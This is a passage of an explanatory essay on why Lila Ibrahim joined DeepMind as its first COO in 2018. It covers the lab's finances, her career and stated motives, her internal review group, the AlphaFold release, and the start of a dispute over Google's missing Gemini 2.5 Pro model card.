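# Why Lila Ibrahim joined DeepMind in 2018, and what she did there

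## DeepMind in 2018 and the executive it hired

Lila Ibrahim is an American engineer and technology executive. In April 2018 she became the first chief operating officer of DeepMind, the artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google had bought four years earlier. A chief operating officer, or COO, manages an organisation's daily operations, such as staffing, budgets and the processes that connect teams, while the chief executive usually controls its scientific or commercial direction.

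Ibrahim had never worked in AI when she accepted the post at DeepMind, after more than 50 hours of interviews. DeepMind was then a research laboratory that had just doubled its staff and was losing about £300 million a year. She has said many times that she joined because of the good the technology could do, its risks, and the values of the people building it. In January 2026 she moved to a new post there, chief AI readiness officer, in which she helps governments and the public prepare for more capable AI.

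### A laboratory for building AGI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis was chief executive until August 2026, when he handed over the daily running of the laboratory and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Before DeepMind, he had made commercial video games, and he had met Legg at a neuroscience unit at University College London. The laboratory's researchers combined both interests by borrowing ideas from the brain and testing them on games.

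DeepMind's founders aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Hassabis set a demanding test for AGI, which was whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. He also said that DeepMind had always kept the same definition, while others had watered theirs down. The goal was unusual for a company in 2018. Perrigo recalls that as late as 2022, people in the field saw even admitting the possibility of AGI as fringe.

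DeepMind's actual results by then were narrower. Its program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, in 2016, and Ke Jie, the world number one, in 2017. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, so these wins impressed people who had been indifferent to chess programs. *2017* (2017), DeepMind's own review of that year, describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game without using any human knowledge of it. The review also describes WaveNet, a speech-generation system that DeepMind's engineers made 1,000 times faster in about a year. Google then used it for the US English and Japanese voices of its Assistant.

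### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind hires Lila Ibrahim as first chief operating officer* (2018). Other reports at the time ranged from $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind wanted Google's money. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, in which Hassabis sells because he understands that whoever can keep paying for advanced AI will win the contest to build it. Mallaby knew how the contest had gone when he wrote, so the motive may look tidier now than it did in 2014. But it fits the accounts, and Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists pursue long projects without worrying much about revenue. Hassabis and Suleyman later tried to take the company out of Google again.

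The founders attached conditions to the sale, and accounts of the military one differ. Perrigo describes a pledge that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. In 2024 TIME described a promise covering military and surveillance uses. A former employee, writing in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement ruled out "military or intelligence purposes". The difference matters because much intelligence and surveillance work has nothing to do with weapons. It seems safe to say that some bar on military use existed. In 2025, when the pledge was no longer in force, Perrigo put it to Hassabis that he had signed a contract to that effect. Hassabis defended the changes Google had made since and did not dispute that the contract had existed.

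The other reported condition was an ethics board to oversee how Google used the technology. Google and DeepMind set up a board, but both declined to say who sat on it, so outsiders could not tell whether it did anything.

### Seven hundred people and a growing loss

In late 2017, Hassabis said that DeepMind had doubled its headcount to 700 in twelve months (eFinancialCareers, 2019). In April 2018, Bloomberg reported that the company had more than 700 people in four research labs, plus a satellite office in Menlo Park, California.

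DeepMind files annual accounts at Companies House, the British business registry, so the cost of this growth is public. The figures for 2016 and 2017 come mainly from Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions*. The 2018 figures and the second loss figure for 2017 come from Lanxon's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019).

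| £ million | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 40.3 | 54.4 | 102.8 |
| Staff costs | 104.7 | 200 | 398 |
| Loss before tax (Business Insider) | 126.6 | 281.9 | |
| Loss (Lanxon) | | 302.2 | 470.2 |

Staff costs roughly doubled two years running, and in 2017 and 2018 they were almost four times revenue. The 2017 total works out at about £285,000 per person for a staff of 700. The true average was probably higher, since DeepMind employed fewer than 700 people for most of that year, although the total also includes pensions and travel. DeepMind's 2018 loss was larger than the £400 million Google had reportedly paid for the company.

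A spokeswoman told Business Insider that the revenue mostly came from work for Google itself, such as using AI to cool the company's data centres and improving the Assistant. The health projects earned nothing. DeepMind owed £1.04 billion due within the year, including an £883 million loan from Alphabet, Google's parent company. Lanxon notes that DeepMind had written assurances of financial support for at least another year. It was in no danger of going under, but it depended completely on Alphabet's continued funding.

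Ibrahim started at the end of April 2018, after DeepMind's staff had doubled in 2017. She was not responsible for that growth, which was a reason to create her job. The 2018 accounts cover only about eight months of her time there.

### Why a research laboratory would want a COO

A few dozen researchers can manage themselves because they know what everyone else is doing and the founders can settle most disputes in person. This stops working at 700 people in several cities. DeepMind also lacked the customer feedback that tells an ordinary company fairly quickly whether it is spending money on the wrong things. Its main customer was its owner, and its main product was research that might take years to prove useful, so it had to decide internally who got staff and computing power.

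DeepMind's work had also become very varied. Bloomberg described two separate divisions, one for pure research and another for applications, particularly in health. By the end of 2017, four trusts in Britain's National Health Service had signed up for Streams, a phone app that sends clinicians alerts about their patients, and DeepMind had joined a study of whether machine learning could improve breast cancer detection. A technical safety team worked on keeping future systems dependable and under human control. In October 2017 the company opened DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit to study the effects of AI on the world. DeepMind was also co-chairing the Partnership on AI, which brings competing companies together with academics and charities.

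In 2017, Britain's data protection regulator found that DeepMind's data-sharing deal with the Royal Free hospital in London, its first partner on Streams, was illegal. DeepMind published the lessons it drew from the finding, and a panel of independent reviewers began issuing annual reports on its health work. The problem was with agreements and the handling of patient records, which a company expects its operations staff to get right, and not with the quality of the science.

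### The job Hassabis described

On 11 April 2018 DeepMind announced the appointment in a blog post, *Our first COO Lila Ibrahim takes DeepMind to the next level* (Hassabis, 2018). Hassabis began with DeepMind itself, where machine learning experts worked with neuroscientists, physicists, roboticists and ethicists. He wrote that this kind of collaboration "requires a unique type of organisation", and he wanted one that combined the rigour and long-term thinking of the best scientific institutions with the focus and pace of a good startup.

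A scientific institute can leave someone alone with a problem for a decade, but a startup that did so would run out of money. With Google paying, DeepMind could try to be both, but somebody had to work out what that meant for deadlines, promotions and closing projects. This seems to be the job Hassabis had in mind when he described Ibrahim as "partnering with me to design, build and manage our next phase of growth". He put "manage" last, apparently because he expected that much of the organisation would have to be invented first.

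Hassabis's announcement did not list Ibrahim's duties or say whom she would report to, and Bloomberg's story of the same day added nothing on either point. There are hints about her rank, since he presented her as his partner in the work and, in his closing lines, named her alongside his co-founders, Legg and Suleyman. The closest source to a list of her duties is Constellation Research's *Lila Ibrahim*, a biography she wrote at some later date as COO, which lists teams in engineering, virtual environments, programme management and operations. Engineering and virtual environments suggest a post closer to the research than the usual mix of finance, offices and personnel, though she may not have had all of these teams from her first day.

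### Ibrahim's career before DeepMind

Ibrahim traces her interest in engineering to her father, an electrical engineer who grew up as an orphan in Lebanon. In the Masters of Scale podcast interview *How Google DeepMind is building AI that can help humanity*, she remembers him coming home from work, setting out paper and coloured pencils, and drawing designs for microchips used in devices such as heart pacemakers. She studied electrical engineering at Purdue University in Indiana, then joined the chipmaker Intel, where she had been an intern. She says she had an "anti-computer mentality" at the time, but she went on to help design the Pentium, the processor in a large share of 1990s personal computers.

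She stayed at Intel for 18 years and moved steadily away from chip design. In the 1990s she went to Japan to work on DVD and USB when few people had heard of either. Later she led the group that made products for emerging markets, and she served as chief of staff to Craig Barrett, Intel's chief executive. A chief of staff works through a leader's agenda and follows up on decisions across the company, usually with a small team and relying heavily on the leader's authority. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*, writes that by the time she left in 2010 she was "in charge of 85,000 people", but that figure is probably the size of Intel's workforce rather than the number of people who reported to her.

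She went from Intel to Kleiner Perkins, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, as chief of staff to John Doerr, one of its best-known investors. There she saw how a wide range of founders built companies, but she missed doing the building herself. "I'm an operator at heart," she told Masters of Scale. So in August 2013 she joined Coursera, an online provider of university courses that Kleiner Perkins had invested in. Coursera had about 40 people when she started, and Hassabis credited her in his announcement with leading its growth. She was its president and then its COO before leaving in November 2017.

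Her work at Coursera is the closest match on this list to what DeepMind needed, since she had already taken a young company through fast growth. The fit was imperfect, because Coursera had courses to sell and students to count, and DeepMind had neither. Her time at Intel probably helped there, because a chipmaker also has to plan around expensive research that takes years to reach a customer. Hassabis mentioned her technical and organisational experience, and called her a passionate advocate for social impact. Bloomberg reported that she had co-founded and chaired Team4Tech, a non-profit that sends technology professionals to help teach science to underprivileged children.

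The obvious gap in her experience was AI. "I didn't have a background in machine learning or artificial intelligence," she said on the podcast, and Royle adds that she had no formal background in research either. This may not have mattered much for the daily work of a COO. DeepMind had hundreds of people who understood machine learning, and the Royal Free affair suggests it had fewer who were good at the other work of running a company. The gap matters more for understanding why she joined. An engineer of her experience could follow an explanation of how the systems worked, but she was less able than a researcher to judge how far the technology would go or how dangerous it might become. On those questions, she probably had to rely a good deal on the people trying to hire her.

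## Why she says she took the job

Ibrahim left Coursera in her late forties, planning to take a year off, work on her non-profit and think carefully about the next stage of her career. She was not looking for a job when DeepMind approached her. Her fullest account of what happened next is an interview with the podcast Pioneers of AI, and Masters of Scale has published the transcript. The episode came out in July 2025, so she was recalling events from more than seven years earlier.

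### An introduction and 50 hours of interviews

Ibrahim's year off ended early because of John Doerr, whose chief of staff she had been at Kleiner Perkins. Doerr sat on Alphabet's board and wanted her to meet "this one entrepreneur", almost certainly Hassabis. Ibrahim says she "eventually caved in" and agreed to a single meeting as a favour to him. As an Alphabet director, Doerr had good reason to want a capable manager at a subsidiary that was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, so his advice was not neutral. But he had also worked closely with her, and could judge better than most recruiters whether she would suit DeepMind.

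In the podcast interview, she described two doubts about taking the job. She was inexperienced in AI, and she lived in Silicon Valley while the job was in London. These were ordinary doubts about working abroad in an unfamiliar field, not about whether DeepMind should be building AI at all.

She then spent 50 hours in interviews before deciding that "it was the right role and I was the right person for it". Royle says she spent more than 50 hours and dates the interviews to 2017. Ibrahim left Coursera in November of that year, so if the date is right, she either started talking to DeepMind before she left or did most of the interviews within a few weeks. The interviews may also have continued into 2018, because DeepMind did not announce her appointment until April.

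Her phrase about the right role and the right person suggests she wanted to judge both the job and her own fitness for it. She seems to have kept wondering whether she was the right person, since the Financial Times profiled her in July 2021 under the headline "It's hard not to go through imposter syndrome". Remarks she made elsewhere are the best clues to whether she thought it was the right role. In 2018 she praised the care that had gone into building DeepMind as an organisation, and in 2022 she wrote that she "could tell" its founders and staff shared her focus on social impact. She had never worked with these people, so she would have formed that view mainly by talking to them, and she probably used a good part of the interviews to judge their motives.

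How large a part is unknown, because Ibrahim has not given a public breakdown of whom she met or what she asked. DeepMind was also interviewing her and had its own reasons to be thorough. A long process can let a candidate make sure a job is the right next step, as the podcast's host, Rana el Kaliouby, suggested, but the 50 hours could also easily have gone on budgets, reporting lines and the move to London.

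### What she said in 2018

Ibrahim gave only one of her explanations at the time of the decision, in a short statement in the blog post where Hassabis announced her appointment. She called AI one of the most transformative technologies of the time and wrote that people had "only just begun to recognise its potential for positive impact". She also praised DeepMind's team for its scientific record, its "strong commitment to ethics and values", and the care it put into the organisation.

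When she joined, she already cited the good that AI could do and the character of the people building it, two of the reasons she gives today. She did not mention risk, but that is weak evidence that she was unconcerned about it, because new executives rarely use a welcome announcement to talk about what could go wrong, and a company would probably cut the passage if they did. Her praise for the team's ethics also makes more sense if she thought the technology could do harm in the wrong hands.

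The following year, Purdue University, where she had studied, mentioned risk in a notice for a talk she gave there. It told students that she would explain why collaboration between disciplines was central to progress in AI and to "mitigating against the risks it brings". The organisers probably chose the wording. The notice also presents risk as something she dealt with at work, without indicating whether it had influenced her decision to take the job.

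### The computer laboratory in Lebanon

Ibrahim gave a longer explanation in May 2022 in *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly*, an essay on DeepMind's website. Her account begins in 2000, when she took a sabbatical from Intel to visit the orphanage in Lebanon where her father grew up. She spent two months there, installing 20 PCs in its first computer laboratory and training students and teachers to use them. She said on Pioneers of AI that the orphanage had about a thousand students.

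She had gone to honour her father, and while there she realised that millions of people would never be able to use many of the products she was building at Intel unless the industry made a real effort to reach them. Computers were speeding up progress in some places and leaving others further behind. She writes that she went home, rethought her career, and from then on wanted to build technology with a lasting benefit to society. She joined DeepMind "in large part" because she saw the same aim in its founders and team.

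Ibrahim's career supports her story reasonably well, even though the story leads suspiciously neatly from an early experience to her current employer. According to Purdue's profile of her, after the sabbatical she went on running Intel's international developer conference until 2004, then spent three years as chief of staff. She took over Intel's education group only in 2007, so she may have tidied up the turning point. The evidence after that is solid. She delivered 400,000 computers in Portugal and trained 30,000 teachers there in one year, and in 2010 the Anita Borg Institute gave her an award for social impact. Her interest in social impact is real and older than the job, since all of this happened well before DeepMind had any reason to present her as a responsible executive.

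Of her public explanations for joining, this essay is the first in which she discusses harm from AI in detail. She warns that badly designed systems could amplify human biases, for example in hiring and policing, and says developers must account for bad effects as well as good ones. She gives a shared purpose as her reason for joining DeepMind. She raises the risks when discussing how the work should be done, and does not say they drew her to the company.

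### How risk became part of the story

In May 2023 Ibrahim signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This gave journalists an obvious reason to ask how she could sign it and also help to run an AI laboratory. The Next Web (2023) interviewed her soon afterwards and introduced her as someone with a close view of both the threats and the opportunities. That September, TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) listed her among the leaders.

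By December 2024 at the latest, the 50 hours of interviews had become part of the explanation for why she took the job. CNN introduced its video about them, *Why the COO of one of the world's foremost AI companies spent*, which runs under two minutes, as her experience of "weighing the risks and benefits" of working on AI. That wording is CNN's and may be more pointed than what she said. Still, it gives the interviews a different purpose from her podcast account seven months later, in which she talks about her inexperience and living in California.

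Both versions could be true. She may have worried about both moving abroad and the future of humanity, and mentioned whichever was relevant to the interviewer's question. But her memory may also have changed to fit later events. Few people outside the field would have asked a new COO about extinction in 2018, but the question was common by 2024, so she may now remember the risks as a bigger part of her decision than they were.

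On the podcast she also called taking the job "a moral calling", after warning that this might sound cheesy. She and el Kaliouby were talking about education and about technology as a way out of poverty, and Ibrahim went on to say that AI should be built with communities, "so it happens with them and not to them". In that context, the phrase is much closer to the orphanage story than to the Statement on AI Risk, although on its own it could suggest that she joined to prevent a disaster. She said almost the same thing about communities to TIME in August 2026, and it is one of the most consistent themes in her explanations.

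In the same answer, she said she'd had no idea how much the AI industry would change, and that "all of a sudden" her roundabout career made sense. She also hadn't known in 2018 where her longest-standing interest, education, would meet AI. This suggests the decision wasn't the last step of a plan.

In August 2026, Ibrahim told Royle that growing up as an outsider had taught her to see opportunities that others missed, and that when openings came up she was "the first to raise my hand". She was describing her whole career, and her account fits a little awkwardly with the story of a reluctant candidate doing Doerr a favour. But it is believable, because a new post at an unusual laboratory was the same kind of bet as her move to Japan for Intel. Although she publicly credits conscience for her decision, ambition and curiosity probably played a part too, as they do for most people who take interesting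 jobs.

All of these explanations come from Ibrahim, who still works for DeepMind, and several appeared in friendly outlets. DeepMind published the 2018 statement and the 2022 essay, and TIME disclosed a technology partnership with Google beneath its 2026 profile. This doesn't make her insincere, but it does mean that the reasons she has repeated since 2018, the benefits of AI and the team's values, deserve more confidence than the later suggestion that she spent the interviews weighing AI's dangers.

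### What she learned from computers and the internet

Ibrahim often explains her concern about AI by comparing it with the technologies she worked on earlier. The lessons she has drawn from them don't all support the same conclusion.

In the 2022 essay, Ibrahim was concerned that computers reached too few people, but in December 2024 she was worried about how fast AI can spread. *Building AI that benefits humanity* (Mai, 2024), a Google marketing article, quotes her as saying that computers and the internet needed a lot of hardware, infrastructure and policy before they could spread, whereas a new AI model is available worldwide as soon as a company releases it. Slow adoption had left people out, but it had also given schools, employers and governments some time to adjust. She concluded that companies have to think about whether communities are ready.

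On the podcast she gave a more cheerful example: around the year 2000, people asked whether computers would displace farmers and teachers. She thinks computers changed how they worked and opened up opportunities they hadn't imagined, and she expects AI to do something similar. This is an argument for patience with new technology, and it could equally support worrying less.

Ibrahim described the harshest lesson in August 2026. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) reports her view that businesses did not talk enough about what could go wrong as the internet and social media grew. She said "we" had not discussed the risks properly when "making investment decisions". She had been a partner at a venture capital firm in the years when social media grew fastest, so she seems to include herself in the criticism, though she names no particular investment.

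This would be a strong reason for an investor to move to a laboratory where people did talk about risk. That same month, TIME quoted her as saying that she had seen in her career what happens "when we get technology right, and what happens when we don't". But she made both remarks more than eight years after joining, and offered neither as her reason for doing so. The lesson fits the decision well, but she may have drawn it, or at least put it this firmly, only afterwards.

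The examples all reflect a belief that a technology's effects depend on choices people make while building and spreading it. Her case for working at DeepMind rests heavily on this belief.

### The argument behind her reasons

She has never set out her reasons as a formal argument, but they make one when put together. She has stated four of its premises in public:

- AI could do an enormous amount of good, such as helping to treat disease.
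- It could also do serious harm.
- How people build and release it will largely decide which of these happens.
- DeepMind's founders and staff care about building it well.

It does not yet follow that she should work there. Someone could accept all four and decide to become a regulator, or to fund DeepMind's critics, or to take the year off. To get to the job, the argument also needs some premises that she leaves unsaid:

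- AI will advance at roughly the same pace whether or not she takes part.
- The founders' values will continue to guide DeepMind, even though Google owns it.
- She can make DeepMind more careful than the person it would otherwise have hired.

The premise about Google was probably the hardest to check in 2018. Fifty hours of conversation can tell a candidate a good deal about the people she meets, but much less about what a parent company will want in ten years, when the technology may be worth far more and the founders may have less say. The people who committed DeepMind to ethics did not control the company, yet in her statements about joining, she treats their good intentions as if they more or less settled the matter.

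Whether AI would advance without her was easier to judge. Alphabet was already paying for DeepMind's growth, and other companies were working on AI too. One executive staying in California would not have stopped any of them. But she might have changed the pace, and the most serious objection to her decision is about that possibility.

### Whether joining makes the danger worse

People who worry about advanced AI have long disagreed about whether to work at the laboratories developing it, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, has published both sides. The argument against is that talented staff help a laboratory move faster. If the danger is that AI becomes very powerful before anyone knows how to control it, faster progress leaves less time to find out how. Rivals may also hurry to keep up, which could shorten that time further.

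This applies to a COO more than to most employees. Baird (2026), in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*, describes how in 2017 a friend urged Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Oxford, to apply for a job at DeepMind. Gabriel, who was also an outsider to machine learning, ended up there too. But a philosopher who has no influence on an AI laboratory's ethics has done little to speed up its research, while a COO in the same position has still spent years making everything else run better. Hassabis hired Ibrahim to build and manage DeepMind's growth, so she could not do the job well without making the laboratory more capable.

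The best reply is that DeepMind was going to hire a COO anyway, so Ibrahim should be compared with the next candidate rather than with no COO. Two experienced executives might be about equally good at helping a laboratory grow quickly and still differ a lot in how much they cared about the consequences. A COO also has a say in decisions that an outside critic can't influence, such as which teams get staff and who examines a project before its release. Ibrahim says that one of her first initiatives was to formalise an internal review group to advise on the risks of DeepMind's research, which is at least the kind of influence this reply depends on.

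But this reasoning also reduces the good she could claim to have done. If another COO would have supplied most of the speed, another COO might have supplied most of the care as well, since DeepMind already had a technical safety team and an ethics unit before she arrived. Nor was she an average candidate when it came to speed, because DeepMind wanted her partly for her record of making a young company grow. Her net effect depends on how much extra care she brought compared with how much extra speed, and nobody outside DeepMind can measure either.

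The strength of the objection also depends on the harm in question. Slowing AI research would not help a school without computers, and it would not by itself stop a hiring system from discriminating, whereas careful design and testing might. For the harms Ibrahim wrote about in 2022, a conscientious executive inside the laboratory plausibly does more good than a small delay would, so the objection has little force.

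It has far more force if the harm is human extinction. Ibrahim told Royle in August 2026 that the chance of it was "not zero", but declined to guess at a figure. She also said that reducing the risks and making the most of the opportunities "go hand in hand". That is often true of bias, since a fairer system is usually more useful. It is much less clear for the danger of losing control of AI, because the same research may create both the opportunities and the risk.

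Her decision looks easier to defend on the reasons she gave in 2018 and 2022 than on those she has given since in response to interviewers' questions. As an engineer who wanted a powerful technology to reach more people and liked the values of the team building it, she had good grounds to accept. If she had joined chiefly out of fear of that technology, she would have needed much stronger evidence that she could change what the laboratory did.

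## What she ran as chief operating officer, 2018 to 2025

Ibrahim's responsibilities at DeepMind changed a good deal over almost eight years as COO. By 2025 she was in charge of the laboratory's lawyers, its dealings with governments and its safety work.

### How her functions changed

The short biographies she gave to conferences and other organisations are the best guide to her functions. In the early one for Constellation Research, she listed engineering and virtual environments among her teams, along with groups that assessed "the downstream impacts of our work". So she was already dealing with the possible harms of DeepMind's research when her job was still largely technical. In its profile of July 2021, the Financial Times reported that she oversaw about 500 people. That was half the workforce, so they probably included many engineers.

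Her biography for the World Economic Forum, written after the merger with Google Brain in April 2023, no longer lists engineering among her responsibilities. It lists operations, governance and ethics, policy, communications, and "People & Culture", the personnel department. Her 2025 biography for the Milken Institute, an American think tank, lists partnerships, social impact, external affairs, ethics and responsibility, legal, communications and government relations. Most of these involve dealing with people outside the company.

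The change was probably smaller than the lists suggest. Ibrahim left operations off the Milken list, but a speaker at a policy conference has reason to emphasize her policy work, and in July 2025 she told the podcast Masters of Scale that she still oversaw "all of the central operations". She said the other two large parts of her job were external engagement and "all of our responsibility and frontier safety work", where frontier safety means guarding against severe dangers from the most capable models. Her biography for the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference, divides the job in much the same way and adds that she sat on the AI Council, which advised the British government.

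### Hiring and the merger with Google Brain

DeepMind's staff grew more slowly after Ibrahim arrived. In 2019 eFinancialCareers found 838 employees on LinkedIn. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* reported around 1,000 when the company filed its 2019 accounts, and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported over 1,000 a year later. The last two staff figures in the table come from The Information's 2025 organisation chart, *Google DeepMind*.

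All of these figures are rough, because DeepMind's accounts give no headcount. Other Alphabet companies formally employ the staff and charge DeepMind for them. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) gives those charges for 2022 and 2023, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives the 2024 total.

| Year | Staff | Staff costs of the British company (£ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
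| 2017 | 700 | 200 |
| 2018 | | 398 |
| 2019 | 838 | 468 |
| 2020 | about 1,000 | |
| 2021 | over 1,000 | |
| 2022 | | 594.5 |
| 2023 | 2,500 | 826.2 |
| 2024 | | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 5,600 | |

In Ibrahim's first three years, the staff grew by a little over 40%. The big increase came later, much of it because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, in April 2023. In a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis wrote that the new unit needed to work with "greater speed" and make decisions more simply. He named the people who would lead research and products but did not mention Ibrahim, who kept her post.

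The Information compares March 2025 with "two years ago", which falls within weeks of the merger, so its figure of 2,500 people could cover DeepMind alone or, more probably, both teams together. Staff costs at the British company rose by only 27% between 2019 and 2022, so DeepMind is unlikely to have more than doubled in size by itself. Google then moved in several more teams, including the one behind the Gemini chatbot, so an unknown share of the 3,100 people added by 2025 already worked for Google.

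DeepMind also grew independently of the merger. The British company's staff costs rose 39% in 2023, although its directors wrote that the merger had no impact on its operations that year. Some of the rise may have come from higher pay, since rivals were bidding for the same researchers.

DeepMind also made its first profit while Ibrahim was chief operating officer. It made £43.8 million in 2020, when revenue more than tripled to £826.2 million. But DeepMind still earned its revenue from Alphabet, so Alphabet, rather than Ibrahim, largely decided whether it made a profit.

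The merger probably changed her job more than the headcount did. In 2018 she helped run a laboratory that mainly produced research. By 2025 she described the operations side as organising "to deliver our research and our products into the market", and some of those products had hundreds of millions of users.

### How the internal review group works

Ibrahim's main contribution on responsibility was the internal review group. In her 2022 essay, she writes of "formalising" the group and "evolving" ethical governance, so DeepMind must have had some kind of review before she joined.

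She left the group without a name or specific objective until its members had met several times, because she wanted them to talk candidly about what responsibility meant to them in practice. She says these conversations created the trust that later discussions needed. This is plausible, since people from different disciplines often use the same words for different things, and a researcher who expects to be interrogated won't volunteer doubts. The informal start also makes it hard for an outsider to say when the group began to review anything.

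By September 2022 it was called the Institutional Review Committee. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), which Ibrahim co-wrote, says the committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating experts included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, policy staff, and specialists in safety and security. They could suggest ways to spread a technology's benefits, propose changing or slowing an area of research, or tell a team to consult people outside the company.

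After the merger the group became the Responsibility and Safety Council. A Google DeepMind policy manager used that name by September 2024 in the slides for Belias (2024), *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*. Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* calls the council "our longstanding internal review group" and names Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, as co-chairs. The company had the same wording on its site in February 2025, so Ibrahim was co-chair at least around then. A separate AGI Safety Council under Shane Legg works with the group on extreme risks from future systems.

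Ibrahim told Masters of Scale that the group reviews "all of our models", and that it reviews research areas while staff are still identifying them. Its members and the researchers discuss what could go right and how to make that happen, then what might go wrong and how to reduce the damage. Early review matters because a team will be much less willing to change a project after spending two years on it.

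The group's power is less clear. The company describes it as evaluating, advising, suggesting and endorsing. Those descriptions don't mention a veto, who settles disagreements, or any project the group stopped. Its influence probably owed a lot to Ibrahim's rank, because a team can ignore an ethicist's advice more easily than a request from the COO.

### The Operating Principles and kaizen

DeepMind's reviewers judged projects against its Operating Principles, a list of six commitments and four exclusions. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues list the commitments as social benefit, scientific excellence and integrity, safety and ethics, accountability to people, sharing knowledge responsibly, and diversity, equity and inclusion. DeepMind said it would not pursue weapons, some forms of surveillance, technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights, or technologies likely to cause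 overall harm.

The exclusions limit projects the most. A team can claim some social benefit for almost any project, but it either is or isn't building a weapon. The ban on "overall harm" is much looser, because reviewers have to weigh the expected harm against the expected good, and a laboratory that believes AI will cure diseases can count those cures as a large expected good.

The company's website now says that the group judges work against "our AI Principles", which are Google's. DeepMind had always described its own list as consistent with Google's, so the change may have made little practical difference at first. But Google could now change the standard the group applied, and it has since changed its position on weapons.

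Ibrahim herself added kaizen, a Japanese term for continuous improvement through many small steps. She had learned it while working for Intel in Japan. Under kaizen, everyone who works with a system watches for weaknesses, which takes the humility to admit that something might be broken and enough optimism to try to fix it.

Her worked example is from Coursera. Its courses originally had strict deadlines and ran only a few times a year, which put people off. When Coursera let students start whenever they liked and go at their own pace, enrolment rose but fewer people finished. It then tried sessions that began several times a month, with suggested weekly milestones, which worked better.

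Kaizen suits an online course because mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. It suits AI less well because new models spread quickly, as Ibrahim herself has warned. She concludes that responsibility "should never be a bolt-on" and has to start when a team begins training a model. That is sensible, but she also says that the technology is imperfect, that problems will occur after release, and that what matters then is how quickly the company responds. A quick response may be enough when a chatbot gets facts wrong, but not when a model has helped somebody make a biological weapon.

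### The release of AlphaFold's protein structures

DeepMind's best-documented case of this process is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists can measure these shapes by experiment, but Ibrahim says one protein used to take a doctoral student four or five years. As DeepMind prepared for a 2020 contest that tests predictions against newly measured shapes, its staff realised that AlphaFold might largely solve the problem. They then had to decide what to release and to whom.

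DeepMind lacked expertise in many of the risks, so it consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields such as biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. One worry was that AlphaFold might help someone use proteins to cause harm. DeepMind concluded from the discussions that AlphaFold would not make this meaningfully easier, because many practical barriers remained. Many of the experts argued strongly for free and widespread access.

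The experts also persuaded DeepMind to keep uncertain predictions and label them clearly. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, and DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions with low scores, which could have saved biologists from wasting time on wrong structures. One benefit of keeping them, according to the technology site The Next Web in *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023), was that low confidence turned out to be a good sign that a protein is inherently disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape.

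With the internal review group's endorsement, DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open source code. It also released a free database of protein structures, built with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body. The database began with every protein in the human body and had grown to over 200 million structures by September 2022. DeepMind knew of no misuse at that point. On the experts' advice, it also worked with groups studying neglected diseases. Ibrahim says staff later noticed that few people in Africa were using the database and helped to train researchers there, an example of kaizen, or continuous improvement.

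The consultation improved the release. But AlphaFold was an easy case in one respect, because the experts wanted DeepMind to publish more, which also suited DeepMind. It had no product to protect and much scientific prestige to gain, including, eventually, a Nobel Prize. A harder test would be if reviewers wanted to delay something Google was in a hurry to sell.

### One executive for delivery and responsibility

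From 2023 such cases became much more likely. Ibrahim was responsible both for releasing research and products and for the staff whose advice might delay them.

Companies often give ethics to a small team with no budget, and everyone else learns to work around it. A decent argument for giving it to an executive who also runs operations is that the executive can build a review into the schedule from the start and find people to do it. Ibrahim's example on the podcast was Astra, a prototype assistant. Google DeepMind first demonstrated it at the same time as it published a report on the ethics of such assistants, which would have been hard to arrange if the two groups had worked separately.

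These goals can conflict. If a review delays a launch, the delay counts against the executive in charge of both, and people notice a late product more readily than a harm that careful testing prevented. Banks separate their risk managers from their traders for much the same reason. A co-chair might have helped, but King probably reported to Ibrahim, since King worked on responsibility and Ibrahim said she oversaw all of that work.

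The reviewers were also all employees of the company whose work they reviewed. They decided when to consult outsiders and which ones to consult. Ibrahim ran communications too, so the public learned about the review mainly from people who worked for her. The group may still have done its job well, but outsiders have little evidence besides the company's word, and in 2025 some of them stopped accepting it.

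### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, write that Google had promised this sort of disclosure at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

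On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, called the release "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card once it had collected feedback and improved the model. Improving a model through feedback is close to kaizen, but "experimental" was an odd description of this release because, TIME reported, Google had by then given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

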